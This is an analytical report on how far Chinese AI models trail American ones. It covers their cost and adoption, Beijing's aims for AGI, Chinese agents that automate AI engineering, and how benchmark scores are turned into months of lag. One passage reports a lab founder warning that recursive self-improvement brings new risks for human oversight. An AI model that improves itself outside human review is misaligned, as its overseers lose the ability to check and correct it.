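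Much of the saving comes from engineering. A mixture-of-experts model uses only its most relevant parts to process each token. One of Alibaba's flagship models, for example, has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion at a time. Quantisation stores the parameters as less precise numbers, which can halve the memory a model needs. Luong also cites two less flattering causes, that Chinese customers are unwilling to pay much for software and that Beijing subsidises access to models.

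A low price per token does not guarantee a low price per task. Mowshowitz points out that Moonshot's published scores for K3 come from its highest-effort setting, which typically uses many more tokens than Fable 5 or Sol in similar tests. Max Weinbach, an analyst at Creative Strategies, told MarketWatch that one of OpenAI's smaller models, GPT 5.6 Luna, was better and cheaper than K3.

Adoption has grown quickly by every public count:

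- Chinese open models went from 1.2% of use on OpenRouter in late 2024 to a peak of nearly 30% in 2025, Liu reports.
- In the 30 days to early October 2026, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, with about 85 trillion tokens, and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash was third.
- By March 2026 developers had built more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models.
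- The American company Cursor built its Composer 2 coding agent on Kimi 2.5, and Airbnb relies heavily on Qwen for customer service.

These figures measure volume better than value. OpenRouter's data leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and anyone running a cheap model can afford to use more tokens. Alibaba has released more than 400 open Qwen models, which raises its download count. But the October ranking does support Chan's argument in one respect, because the most popular model on OpenRouter was DeepSeek's, and Artificial Analysis scored some other Chinese models higher.

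An Edelman survey found that 87% of Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans, according to Fortune (2026). Film-makers in China can now use AI to produce a short drama in under five days for about 100,000 yuan ($14,600), a tenth of the usual cost. Chinese companies are expanding robotaxi services abroad and racing to mass-produce humanoid robots, and several sell smartphones whose assistants can operate apps for the user. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) reports that an American study also found Chinese AI impressive in the physical world.

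Luong thinks this could become an advantage that American companies cannot easily copy. Cheap open models spread through factories and robots, the machines generate data, and the data improve the next models. Export controls on chips do little to stop that cycle. The mechanism is plausible but largely unmeasured so far, and Luong says only that the data "may compound".

The main objection is that the rest may depend on frontier capability. Yao made the commercial case at AGI-Next, as translated in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026). Suppose a well-paid engineer gives a model ten tasks a day. The best model gets nine right and a weaker one gets five, and finding and fixing the failures costs more than the weaker model saves. Yao argued that businesses will therefore pay only for the best model, though ordinary consumers hardly notice the difference.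 Robotics may depend on better models too. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, expects explosive growth only after breakthroughs in software and embodied intelligence, meaning AI that controls a physical body. If those breakthroughs come first from the American frontier, China's factories will depend on technology invented elsewhere.

Yao also said something that supports the other side, which is that better deployment of an existing model can bring a company returns of ten or even a hundred times. Both remarks can be true, since a hospital without AI gains a great deal from a decent model, while a software company that already has one wants the best. If Chan is right, Chinese models will keep gaining users even when they fall in the rankings. Chan's view would be hard to defend if businesses began abandoning cheap models for the leading ones, or if a few months' lead allowed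 American companies to automate their own research and widen the gap permanently.

### The cruxes

What is the gap, and how should one measure it? The published estimates do not all describe the same thing.

| Source | Estimate | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Chow | Weeks | The American lead just after K3 |
| Zhang, in China Daily | 2–3 months | About one generation of models |
| Lambert, in Interconnects | 3–5 months | Chinese against American models, or open against closed |
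| Mowshowitz | At least 4 months, probably 6 | K3's overall ability |
| Lee, in NetEase | 3–12 months, averaging 6 | Changes in the lag since R1 |
| Ahmed | Up to 9 months | A forecast |

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting point. Anyone who treats K3 as equal to Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and counts from the launch of Opus 4.8, gets a lag of only 49 days. Estimates of the gap in percentage terms also vary. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7% in March 2026 and Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9% in May, a difference that probably reflects the choice of tests more than any sudden American progress. People who believe in parity and people who believe in a lasting lag could narrow their dispute by agreeing in advance on a set of private questions and a limit on tokens. A lag of under two months on such a test would be strong evidence against a lasting lag, and one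 of over six months would be strong evidence against parity.

Visitors from the Asia Society who attended Shanghai's main AI conference reported in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) that limited computing power is a real constraint on Chinese AI, but one with real workarounds. The lasting-lag view depends on the constraint eventually outweighing the workarounds. If the American advantage in chips keeps growing through 2027 and the lag does not, computing power matters less than Lin thought. If the lag widens, those who hold the parity view will have mistaken a temporary success for a trend.

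US federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites analysts who say this is not the only explanation for the companies' progress. A company that depends on copying can stay close behind the leader but will struggle to pass it, and it will fall back if the leader cuts off access. Every ranking also leaves out unreleased models. If American companies are holding back much stronger systems than their Chinese rivals are, China's true lag is longer than public tests suggest.

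## Three views of what China's leaders want from AI

China's leaders clearly want a lot of AI. Researchers at CSET and at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, believe their plans include AGI. Others think the government mainly wants to make the country more productive while keeping control of it. A third, newer view is that officials are exploring AGI without committing to it, while scientists and company founders urge them on.

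### The leadership is pursuing AGI

Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, describes Chinese policy as resting on "two inseparable pillars". One is frontier research, which would give the Party artificial general intelligence (AGI) under its control. The other is adoption across the economy, which brings commercial value and political legitimacy in the meantime. If Johnson is right, an official who promotes AI in factories is not putting that goal ahead of AGI.

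Much of Johnson's evidence concerns how China organises AI development. Beijing's city government and two national ministries backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), founded in 2020. In 2023 the city adopted measures to pool computing power, create open training datasets and explore new routes to AGI. Anhui province co-hosted an AGI competition that year for more than 300 teams, and some winners could get subsidies worth millions of dollars if they set up locally. Johnson sees this as part of a "new national system", in which the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance put the breakthroughs to use at scale.

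The Wuhan project studied by Hannas and colleagues shows how research and adoption could support each other. In May 2021, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a platform for "autonomously controllable AGI", which would first supply AI to the city's industry, science and commerce. The next year, Peking University opened an institute in the same zone to build a "social simulator", a virtual society of millions of people where officials could test policies. The developers expect an AI that learns from all this human activity to become more general and then to run the city's systems better, which would make adoption one way to develop AGI.

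CSET's researchers also offer an explanation for China's modest spending on giant language models. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collects statements from leading Chinese scientists who doubt that such models can reach human-level intelligence by themselves. Zhu Songchun, BIGAI's founder, compares China's progress with them to climbing Everest when the goal is the moon. The researchers found that the state supports several routes at once, including robots and AI modelled on the brain. A government pursuing several routes could want AGI badly without copying American spending.

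Cities, provinces and institutes account for most of the projects, and local officials who want investment have good reason to give a start-up contest a fashionable name. Johnson's evidence about the national leadership is weaker and relies more on inference. Xi did not use the term AGI in a 2018 speech to the Politburo, but Johnson thinks the speech presupposed it. Johnson also treats an industry ministry's instruction about general-purpose models as AGI policy. By such a broad standard, almost any official support for AI counts as pursuit of AGI, and it is hard to say what would count against the claim. The Wuhan simulator ties the state more firmly to AGI research, but officials would want it for monitoring the population even if it never became intelligent.

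### The leadership wants adoption and control

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, take the opposite view in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China in September 2025. They argue that American companies are racing one another to AGI and using fear of a Chinese rival to justify the race.

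According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and think today's methods are promising but probably inadequate. Top leaders have not made AGI a national target. They hope that AI adoption will help the economy move away from growth based on cheap exports. The timing of policy supports this reading. When models from Z.ai and DeepSeek matched Western ones in 2024, the government had a natural opportunity to order a push for the frontier, but it expanded its support for adoption instead, through the AI Plus programme. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of heavy investment in an AGI version of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. They also point to a law of April 2025 that promised private companies stronger rights, which seems inconsistent with preparing for a centralised crash programme.

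A year later, *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) described officials who want AI in 90% of the economy by 2030, in forms they can monitor and steer. VandeHei traces this to trouble at home. China's population has shrunk for four years, and it has almost as many people over 60 as the United States has people, which helps explain the interest in robots. Youth unemployment is 19%, and consumer demand is weak. VandeHei says the leaders' greatest fear is that someone will turn AI against the Party. In September 2026 China's spy chief, Chen Yixin, publicly warned that AI could serve "cognitive warfare against China".

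These arguments explain current policy well, but they don't rule out larger ambitions. Officials can doubt that AGI is close and still want it, and the shortage of chips would hold back even a government that was eager to build it. VandeHei also reports that both governments expect the country with the most powerful AI to hold power and set global standards. Leaders who believe that have reason to care about frontier AI as well as its use in factories. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke were also writing before the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which mentions AGI separately from general-purpose models. They want Washington to cooperate with Beijing on AI safety, which gives them a stake in the answer. Johnson has a stake on the other side because of an interest in strategic competition.

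### Exploration from above, pressure from below

In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian takes the new plan as a sign that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders are willing to explore AGI but have more urgent uses for AI. Enthusiasm for AGI comes from scientists and founders, many of whom have a different idea of it from the one common in Silicon Valley.

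American labs mostly expect to get there through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the programming and research that produce its successor. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, finds that Chinese researchers more often describe a loop that runs through the physical world. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, has compared it to building a brain and then giving it hands and feet. It has four steps:

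1. A multimodal model takes in images and other signals as well as text. Yan Junjie, the head of the developer MiniMax, says that AGI is inherently multimodal.
2. A world model predicts how the world will change after an action, whereas a language model predicts the next word. The system can use it to test a plan before acting. Researchers at the state-affiliated Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence expected world models to become the main route to AGI in 2026.
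3. A robot, or some other embodied AI, carries out the plan. The real world is more complex than any simulation, so the robot's actions have results that the model did not predict.
4. The results become training data. The model learns from them, and the robot acts again.

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who pioneered this field in China in the 1980s, argues that genuine intelligence emerges only when a system can perceive the world, act on it and learn from what happens. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming (Eddie Wu), argues on more practical grounds that existing data contain only what people have already expressed, so an AI will have to gather its own data to surpass them. No one has built the full loop of perceiving, acting and learning, but Alibaba and Ant Group have released models meant to control robots, and local governments have paid for "boot camps" where hundreds of robots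 practise real tasks.

Scarce computing power makes this route attractive. The country with the most chips should reach AGI first if AGI depends on software agents running vast numbers of experiments. But if machines need to learn from physical work, China's factories become an advantage, and a slower timetable gives Chinese chipmakers a chance to catch up. Qian thinks necessity, official priorities and sincere belief have probably all shaped the theory. American researchers may also favour the theory that suits their country, which has plenty of chips and fewer factories.

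Some of these scientists have access to the leadership. Zheng Nanning, a professor who sees AGI as machines that can act in the physical and social world and adapt to it, briefed the Politburo in April 2025 at a session Xi chaired. The briefing is stronger evidence that Zheng has access to the leaders than that they agree with him. State-backed labs also present AGI research as a contribution to AI Plus, so a scientist and an official can support the same project for different reasons. Other senior figures, such as Gong Ke, who heads an AI strategy institute, and Ren Zhengfei of Huawei, argue that putting AI to practical use matters more for China than pursuing AGI.

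### Self-improvement by another name

Qian warns that Chinese labs may automate AI research without calling it a path to AGI. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, described a system that records AI agents using tools and feeds the records straight back into training. The institute said the system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, said AI was generating 80% of its newly committed code.

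American labs would recognise both as steps towards recursive self-improvement, but neither organisation used the term. The institute wrote instead about "agentic capability" and official adoption targets. Qian doubts that they were hiding anything, since automating research and programming is useful whatever one believes about AGI. An analyst who searched their announcements for "AGI" would still miss the work. The figures come from the developers and are hard to interpret. A hundred new designs may include few good ones, and the share of code that AI writes does not show how much faster the research goes.

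Z.ai has since openly adopted the American term. On 17 September 2026 its founder, Tang Jie, announced what 澎湃新闻's *智谱唐杰披露首个RSI进展* (2026) called the first publicly reported case of recursive self-improvement in production at a Chinese developer. An agent driven by the company's GLM-5.3 model built the system that runs another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on more than 100,000 Chinese chips. The agent tripled the system's initial throughput in under two weeks.

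The agent got stuck less often on writing code than on finding out why performance had dropped. Engineers therefore gave it quick, lightweight tests that identified the code at fault, according to 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026). In one case, the agent traced a delay across two programming languages and cut the overhead of a data transfer from more than 30% to less than 1%. Tang said Z.ai was still far from recursive self-improvement but had the smallest version of the loop. People still set the goals and review every high-risk change.

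That is a real engineering result, but the threefold gain is measured against an early version on chips with immature software, where large improvements are easiest to find. The work made an existing model cheaper to run, which falls short of designing a better one.

### What lab leaders say, and what they gain

DeepSeek does not fit Qian's physical loop well. In July 2026, someone leaked a transcript of a nearly four-hour meeting held that May between its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and potential investors. DeepSeek did not confirm that the transcript was authentic, according to Feng's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (2026).

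Liang described AI progress as a staircase, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). Models learned to reason step by step in 2025 and to work as agents in 2026. The next step is continual learning, in which a model keeps learning over a long period, as a person does. Liang expects such a model to be able to do everything people can do, including develop its own successor, though he thinks the change will be gradual. Robots come after that. Liang thinks world models have little to do with the upper limit of intelligence, and DeepSeek will not build them. Liang's route is much closer to the American one than to the one Qian describes.

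Liang was raising money at the time. *DeepSeek押注AGI路線 創辦人梁文峰：克制本身就是戰略* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026) reports that the round brought in about 51 billion yuan ($7 billion) and valued DeepSeek at about 350 billion yuan, and that the company is preparing to list in Shanghai. Liang hoped for annualised revenue of several hundred million dollars in 2026, so the valuation depends heavily on what investors expect later, and AGI is the most ambitious thing they could expect. But Liang also told them that DeepSeek would stay out of video generation, even though it was a good business, and would probably publish even its strongest models (a promise the company's December policy has since qualified). These were awkward things to tell investors, and the choices they describe make the commitment to AGI more believable.

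Wu, who runs Alibaba, has said that AGI is a certainty and that the ultimate goal is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Johnson cites the remark to show that the "Party-state" now considers general intelligence attainable and necessary. But it is weak evidence of what the Politburo thinks, because Wu is a business executive who benefits when customers expect to need much more of the cloud computing Alibaba sells.

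Z.ai has tended to make declarations about AGI around the time it raises money. Zhang Peng described the brain with hands and feet in an interview shortly before the company listed its shares. In July 2026 Tang sent staff a letter announcing a two-year plan called "Touch High", which covers long tasks, teams of autonomous agents, models that train themselves, and safety. 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026) pointed out that Z.ai had sold HK$31.4 billion of new shares two days before the letter. Tang's September post about self-improvement came five days after another fundraising announcement. Z.ai's shares listed at HK$116.20 in January and peaked at HK$2,980 in June. They closed at HK$740 on the day of the post, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast*.

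The September fundraising documents are better evidence than the letter or the post. Z.ai expected to raise about HK$39.3 billion and assigned about 60% of it to its next model, "fully self-training" and computing infrastructure, according to 量子位's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0*. The company uses "fully self-training" to mean that each model will build the training environments for the next one, help produce the data and improve the software. Z.ai reports how much it has spent from each fundraising, so shareholders can check whether the money is being used. But the 60% also covers ordinary computing costs, and Z.ai gave no separate figure for self-training.

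*China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that in November Tang called recursive self-improvement a critical pathway to AGI and warned of new risks for human oversight. According to CSET's study of Chinese critiques, he had earlier told Chinese audiences that human-level AI would need to be "embodied in the world". He may still think so, but Z.ai's published spending plans prioritize software.

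### Who wants what, and what they mean by AGI

The three views give different answers partly because they concentrate on different people and define AGI differently.

| | Johnson; Hannas and colleagues | The Wire China; VandeHei | Qian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top leaders | Want AGI and adoption together | Want adoption, growth and control | Are exploring AGI but have nearer priorities |
| Scientists and state institutes | Carry out a national AGI policy | Mostly doubt that AGI is imminent | Promote AGI in the language of AI Plus |
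| Companies | Work towards the state's goals | Build models that others can adopt | Pursue AGI by several routes, for mixed reasons |
| AGI | Human-level ability, by any of several routes | Human-level ability that gives whoever gets there first a crucial advantage | In China, often intelligence that learns from the physical world |

Suppose a ministry pays for robots that learn in factories and hopes they will lead to human-level intelligence by 2035. Hannas and colleagues would correctly call that pursuing AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke could still correctly deny that China is racing, because nobody is hurrying to get there first.

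Companies and officials can also want different things. In July 2026, Tang argued that AI security comes from openness, while Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to the best Chinese models (Popa, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, 2026). This disagreement is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Johnson's claim that the state and the companies act together, although a government can mobilise companies that disagree with it.

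A narrower disagreement remains over whether the top leaders, if they want AGI, would give up some adoption, control or spending on other technologies to get it sooner. Johnson's two-pillar account leaves this open because it assumes that the aims never conflict. Qian's account best fits the mixture of eager labs and practical officials, but it is also the hardest to prove wrong, because "AGI-curious" could describe a government that spends a little on AGI or a great deal. It needs a threshold beyond which curiosity would become commitment.

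### The cruxes

Much of Johnson's documentary evidence supports Johnson's conclusion if officials use 通用人工智能 to mean human-level AI. If they usually mean models that can handle many tasks, a good part of that evidence is about something else. A national plan that set a human-level standard, a deadline and a body responsible for meeting it would be strong evidence against the view that leaders want only adoption and control.

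The second crux is whether spending and organisation match what leaders say. Leaders who had made AGI a priority would probably concentrate scarce chips in a few labs, pay for training runs that no customer yet needs, and put a senior official in charge. Leaders who mainly wanted adoption would direct most of the money to users and let the labs find their own investors. If Qian is right, leaders would make small investments in several routes, and a larger one only after a route has shown results.

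Even a large state investment could be ambiguous evidence of what China's leaders want from AI. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (May 2026) reported that a state-backed semiconductor fund was due to help lead DeepSeek's fundraising. 台灣產經新聞網's July coverage of the completed round mentioned Tencent and the battery maker CATL but not the fund. If the fund did invest, it may have been betting on AGI. It may equally have wanted a good customer for Chinese chips, since DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company was buying Huawei's processors to help Huawei build up the software around them.

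## How far Chinese models trail in tests

In the spring of 2026, three organisations published very different figures for the gap between Chinese and American AI. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7%. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models, which were Chinese, trailed by four months. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a lag of eight months.

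The three organisations covered many of the same models, but their figures differ because they used different tests, compared different groups of models and followed different rules for turning scores into a gap. The results agree fairly well once you allow for those differences. The strongest Chinese models released between April and July 2026 were roughly five to nine months behind.

### Turning scores into months

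When people say that China is eight months behind, they usually mean the backward-looking lag, which is how long ago the leader first reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking lag is a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal only if the follower makes the same progress as fast as the leader did. A Chinese company could match what American companies had six months ago and still need a year to match what those companies have today.

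Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into one score per model, on a scale where OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Since September 2024, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year, and American companies have set every record. Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot on 16 July 2026, scores 157.3.

The nearest-model method uses the American record-holders just below and just above K3's score of 157.3. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 156.2 on 5 February and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 on 5 March, so K3 was between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind. The trend-line method uses a straight line fitted to all the record scores. The line reached 157.3 on about 10 February, which gives a lag of 5.1 months.

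The two methods agree here, but they can differ more when companies release models in bunches. scaling01, whose blog post on K3 explains both, prefers the trend line because it treats the two sides alike and shows whether the gap is growing. But the trend line smooths over sudden jumps, so it would underrate K3 if the model were a real break from the earlier trend.

Uncertainty in the score also affects both methods. Epoch's 90% interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, and on the trend line those scores correspond to lags of about seven and three months.

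The measured gap also depends on the date of the calculation, because it shrinks when a stronger Chinese model comes out and then grows until the next one. The day before K3 came out, the best Chinese model in Epoch's data was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and American companies had passed its score seven months earlier. K3 cut the lag to 4.4 months. By 1 September, with no stronger Chinese model in the data, the lag had grown back to nearly six months.

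Epoch's four-month figure also depends on how close two scores must be to count as a match. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date when the record-holder was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results. The open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of those recalculations. This rule is lenient, and the average lag rose to six months when Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher.

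Scores differed by an average of 8 points over the same period. Epoch compares this to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Writers could therefore use the same data to report a lag of four months, six months or more than eight.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains. Two of the benchmarks, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, used private questions.

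| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
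| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| All | Estimated overall score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

To get the overall scores, CAISI used item response theory, a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

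p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties that best explained all the results, from 35 models and 16 benchmarks, giving each domain equal weight. It then reported ability on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.)

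V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, each give or take 28 points. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If V4 solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), GPT-5.5's odds are 14 to 1, so it succeeds about 93% of the time.

On a harder task that V4 solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61% of the time, and on an easy one that V4 solves 90% of the time, it should succeed 99% of the time. The difference in ability is the same in all three cases, but the difference in success rates ranges from 9 to 51 percentage points. This is why the mathematics tests, on which every model in the table scored at least 92%, do little to distinguish the models. Each benchmark also mixes easy and hard tasks, so readers should not expect overall scores of 93% against 50%.

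The formula assumes that a single ability explains all of a model's results, which is only roughly true. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests, but was far behind it on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the cyber test. In November 2025, CAISI had found the same unevenness in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which came within a point of GPT-5 on a broad test of knowledge but was 33 points behind it on one of the cyber tests. The eight-month lag is an average of smaller and larger ones. It also depends on how the tests are weighted. ARC-AGI-2 is the only one of the nine tests that covers abstract reasoning, so it counts as much as the three mathematics tests together. CAISI would probably have found a shorter lag without it.

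### What DeepSeek reported

V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, according to DeepSeek's own figures. CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's figures could be accurate and still make the gap look smaller, because a developer chooses which results to publish. V4 looked level with the American models on the tests in DeepSeek's technical report but fell behind on several that the report did not include.

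Contamination may explain some of the difference. A model is contaminated if its training data included the test questions or close variants of them. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by only 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, but by 34 on the private PortBench. Part of the reason is that strong models score near the top of the public test, which leaves less room for a gap. But comparing odds roughly allows for this, and GPT-5.5's lead was still larger on the private test, where its odds of success were about 4.5 times V4's, compared with about 1.5 times on the public one.

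This is not proof of contamination, since the two tests ask for different work. In SWE-Bench Verified a model fixes reported faults in existing programs, while in PortBench it rewrites a whole program in another language. V4 also did poorly on the cyber test, whose questions are public. (CAISI estimated V4's score there from a sample of the tasks.)

CAISI found a similar mismatch two months later. Z.ai said its GLM-5.2, released in June, fell between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, significantly worse than Opus 4.6 and no better than V4.

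China's estimated lag fell from eight months to six between the two evaluations, but some of that drop may come from changes to the tests. CAISI had removed ARC-AGI-2, one of V4's weakest tests, and added another cyber benchmark.

### Objections to the eight-month figure

Critics attacked the V4 evaluation as soon as it appeared. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) describes a popular discussion thread that called it a "hit piece" and objected to the choice of held-out benchmarks. The critics have a point, because outsiders cannot inspect private questions and have to trust that they are fair. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance rather than selecting them based on results. Committing in advance rules out the most obvious kind of cheating, but a biased tester could still choose tests that suit American models.

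CAISI, which ran the tests, is part of the US government and so has a stake in the results. It describes itself as a key part of efforts to secure American leadership in AI, and when it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". An evaluator with less at stake should check CAISI's results.

Epoch's index provides an independent check on CAISI's estimates. V4 scores 149.2 on the index, just below GPT-5's 150, so Epoch and CAISI independently matched V4 to the same American model. Epoch's scores put GLM-5.2 seven to nine months behind, depending on the method, while CAISI put it six months behind. If CAISI were exaggerating the American lead, its estimate would have been longer than Epoch's.

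CAISI might also have run the Chinese models badly. It ran V4 on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests it used Z.ai's own prompt, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. These checks make a faulty set-up unlikely on question-and-answer tests. They provide less assurance for PortBench and the cyber tests, where a model uses tools over many steps and its score can depend on the software that connects it to them. CAISI used the same simple agent software for every model, which is fair but may leave some models scoring below their best.

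A commenter on a Hacker News thread, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, complained that CAISI had left out Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Both came out shortly before V4, and Epoch scores both slightly higher than V4. The difference equals about six weeks of progress at the frontier, so including them might have brought China's lag closer to seven months, though the margins of error overlap.

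The same commenter said the evaluation missed the value for money of Chinese models. CAISI did compare V4's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that was neither significantly worse on public tests nor significantly more expensive per token. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. In September 2025, by contrast, CAISI had found that a comparable American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best.

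The cost comparison is limited because CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, which leaves out the cost of failures, and excluded both held-out benchmarks for technical reasons. A customer choosing V4 over GPT-5.5 would save more than this comparison shows but get a much weaker model, and a lower price does not reduce V4's lag in capability.

### Why percentages mislead

The 2.7% gap in Stanford's AI Index comes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into Elo-style ratings, and in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points. Many readers took the 2.7% figure to mean near equality. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) summarised the AI Index as showing that the gap had largely closed.

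On that kind of scale, a 39-point lead means that voters should prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time (1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400))). This is only a slight preference, and it comes from people comparing single answers, so it does not show how the models would compare on a day's work in a large program.

Converting the 39-point gap to 2.7% adds nothing and can mislead. The percentage comes from dividing 39 by a rating of roughly 1,450, but Arena's ratings have no true zero, so only the differences between them are meaningful. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the gap would become nearly 9%, even though voters would still prefer the American model 56% of the time.

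The scores from CAISI and Epoch have no true zero either, so the percentage gap between two models depends on the scale. V4 is 37% below GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale and 6% below it on Epoch's, though the two organisations largely agree on how good V4 is. Kimi K3 scores about 3% below Anthropic's Fable 5 on Epoch's index, and that same score puts it about five months behind the American frontier.

Bloomberg Intelligence's figure needs similar caution. According to China Daily, it fell from 15% early in 2026 to about 3% by October. ChinaTechNews's account of the June figure also mentions LiveBench, a public ranking of language models. If Bloomberg's percentages compare shares of correct answers, they have a true zero, but they depend heavily on how hard the questions are. For example, V4's score is 6% below GPT-5.5's on GPQA-Diamond and 44% below on PortBench.

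As old tests become easy for all models, the percentage gap between them will shrink even if the lag in months stays the same. The fall from 15% to 3% in under a year is still worth noticing, because K3 and other strong models came out in that time. The evidence would be better if Bloomberg had also shown that the gap narrowed on tests that remain difficult.

### Kimi K3 on two indexes

K3's estimated lag depends heavily on the choice of test, even when the method stays the same. The day after K3's announcement, scaling01 calculated that it was about 1.5 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index by the nearest-model method and 2.9 months behind by the trend line. On a preliminary version of Epoch's index, the figures were 5.3 and 6.1 months. Epoch later gave K3 a slightly higher score, which lowers both of its figures to about five months.

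The two indexes combine test results differently. Artificial Analysis chooses the weight of each test by hand, and in July it gave 58% of the total to agent tasks and short coding problems, which are among K3's strengths. Epoch estimates how difficult each test is and how sharply it separates strong models from weaker ones. scaling01 considers Artificial Analysis's index a good guide to everyday usefulness and Epoch's a better measure of general ability.

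Moonshot's own selection of benchmarks was more flattering than either. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agent tasks. The selection included little advanced mathematics and nothing on cyber, biology, chemistry or the handling of very long documents. Epoch tested K3 on its FrontierMath problems, which are much harder than the school competitions in CAISI's table, and K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Moonshot's results support the claim that K3 was close to the frontier in coding, but not that it was level overall.

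scaling01 also estimated a forward-looking lag. The target was Mythos Preview, a more powerful model that Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026, with an estimated score of 161 on Epoch's index. If Moonshot and Z.ai kept improving at their recent rates, they would reach that score in the last days of December 2026, between eight and nine months after the launch. Allowing for uncertainty in the two companies' rates of progress gives a range of about 7 to 12 months. A line through the best Chinese models from all developers gives a later date, in March 2027.

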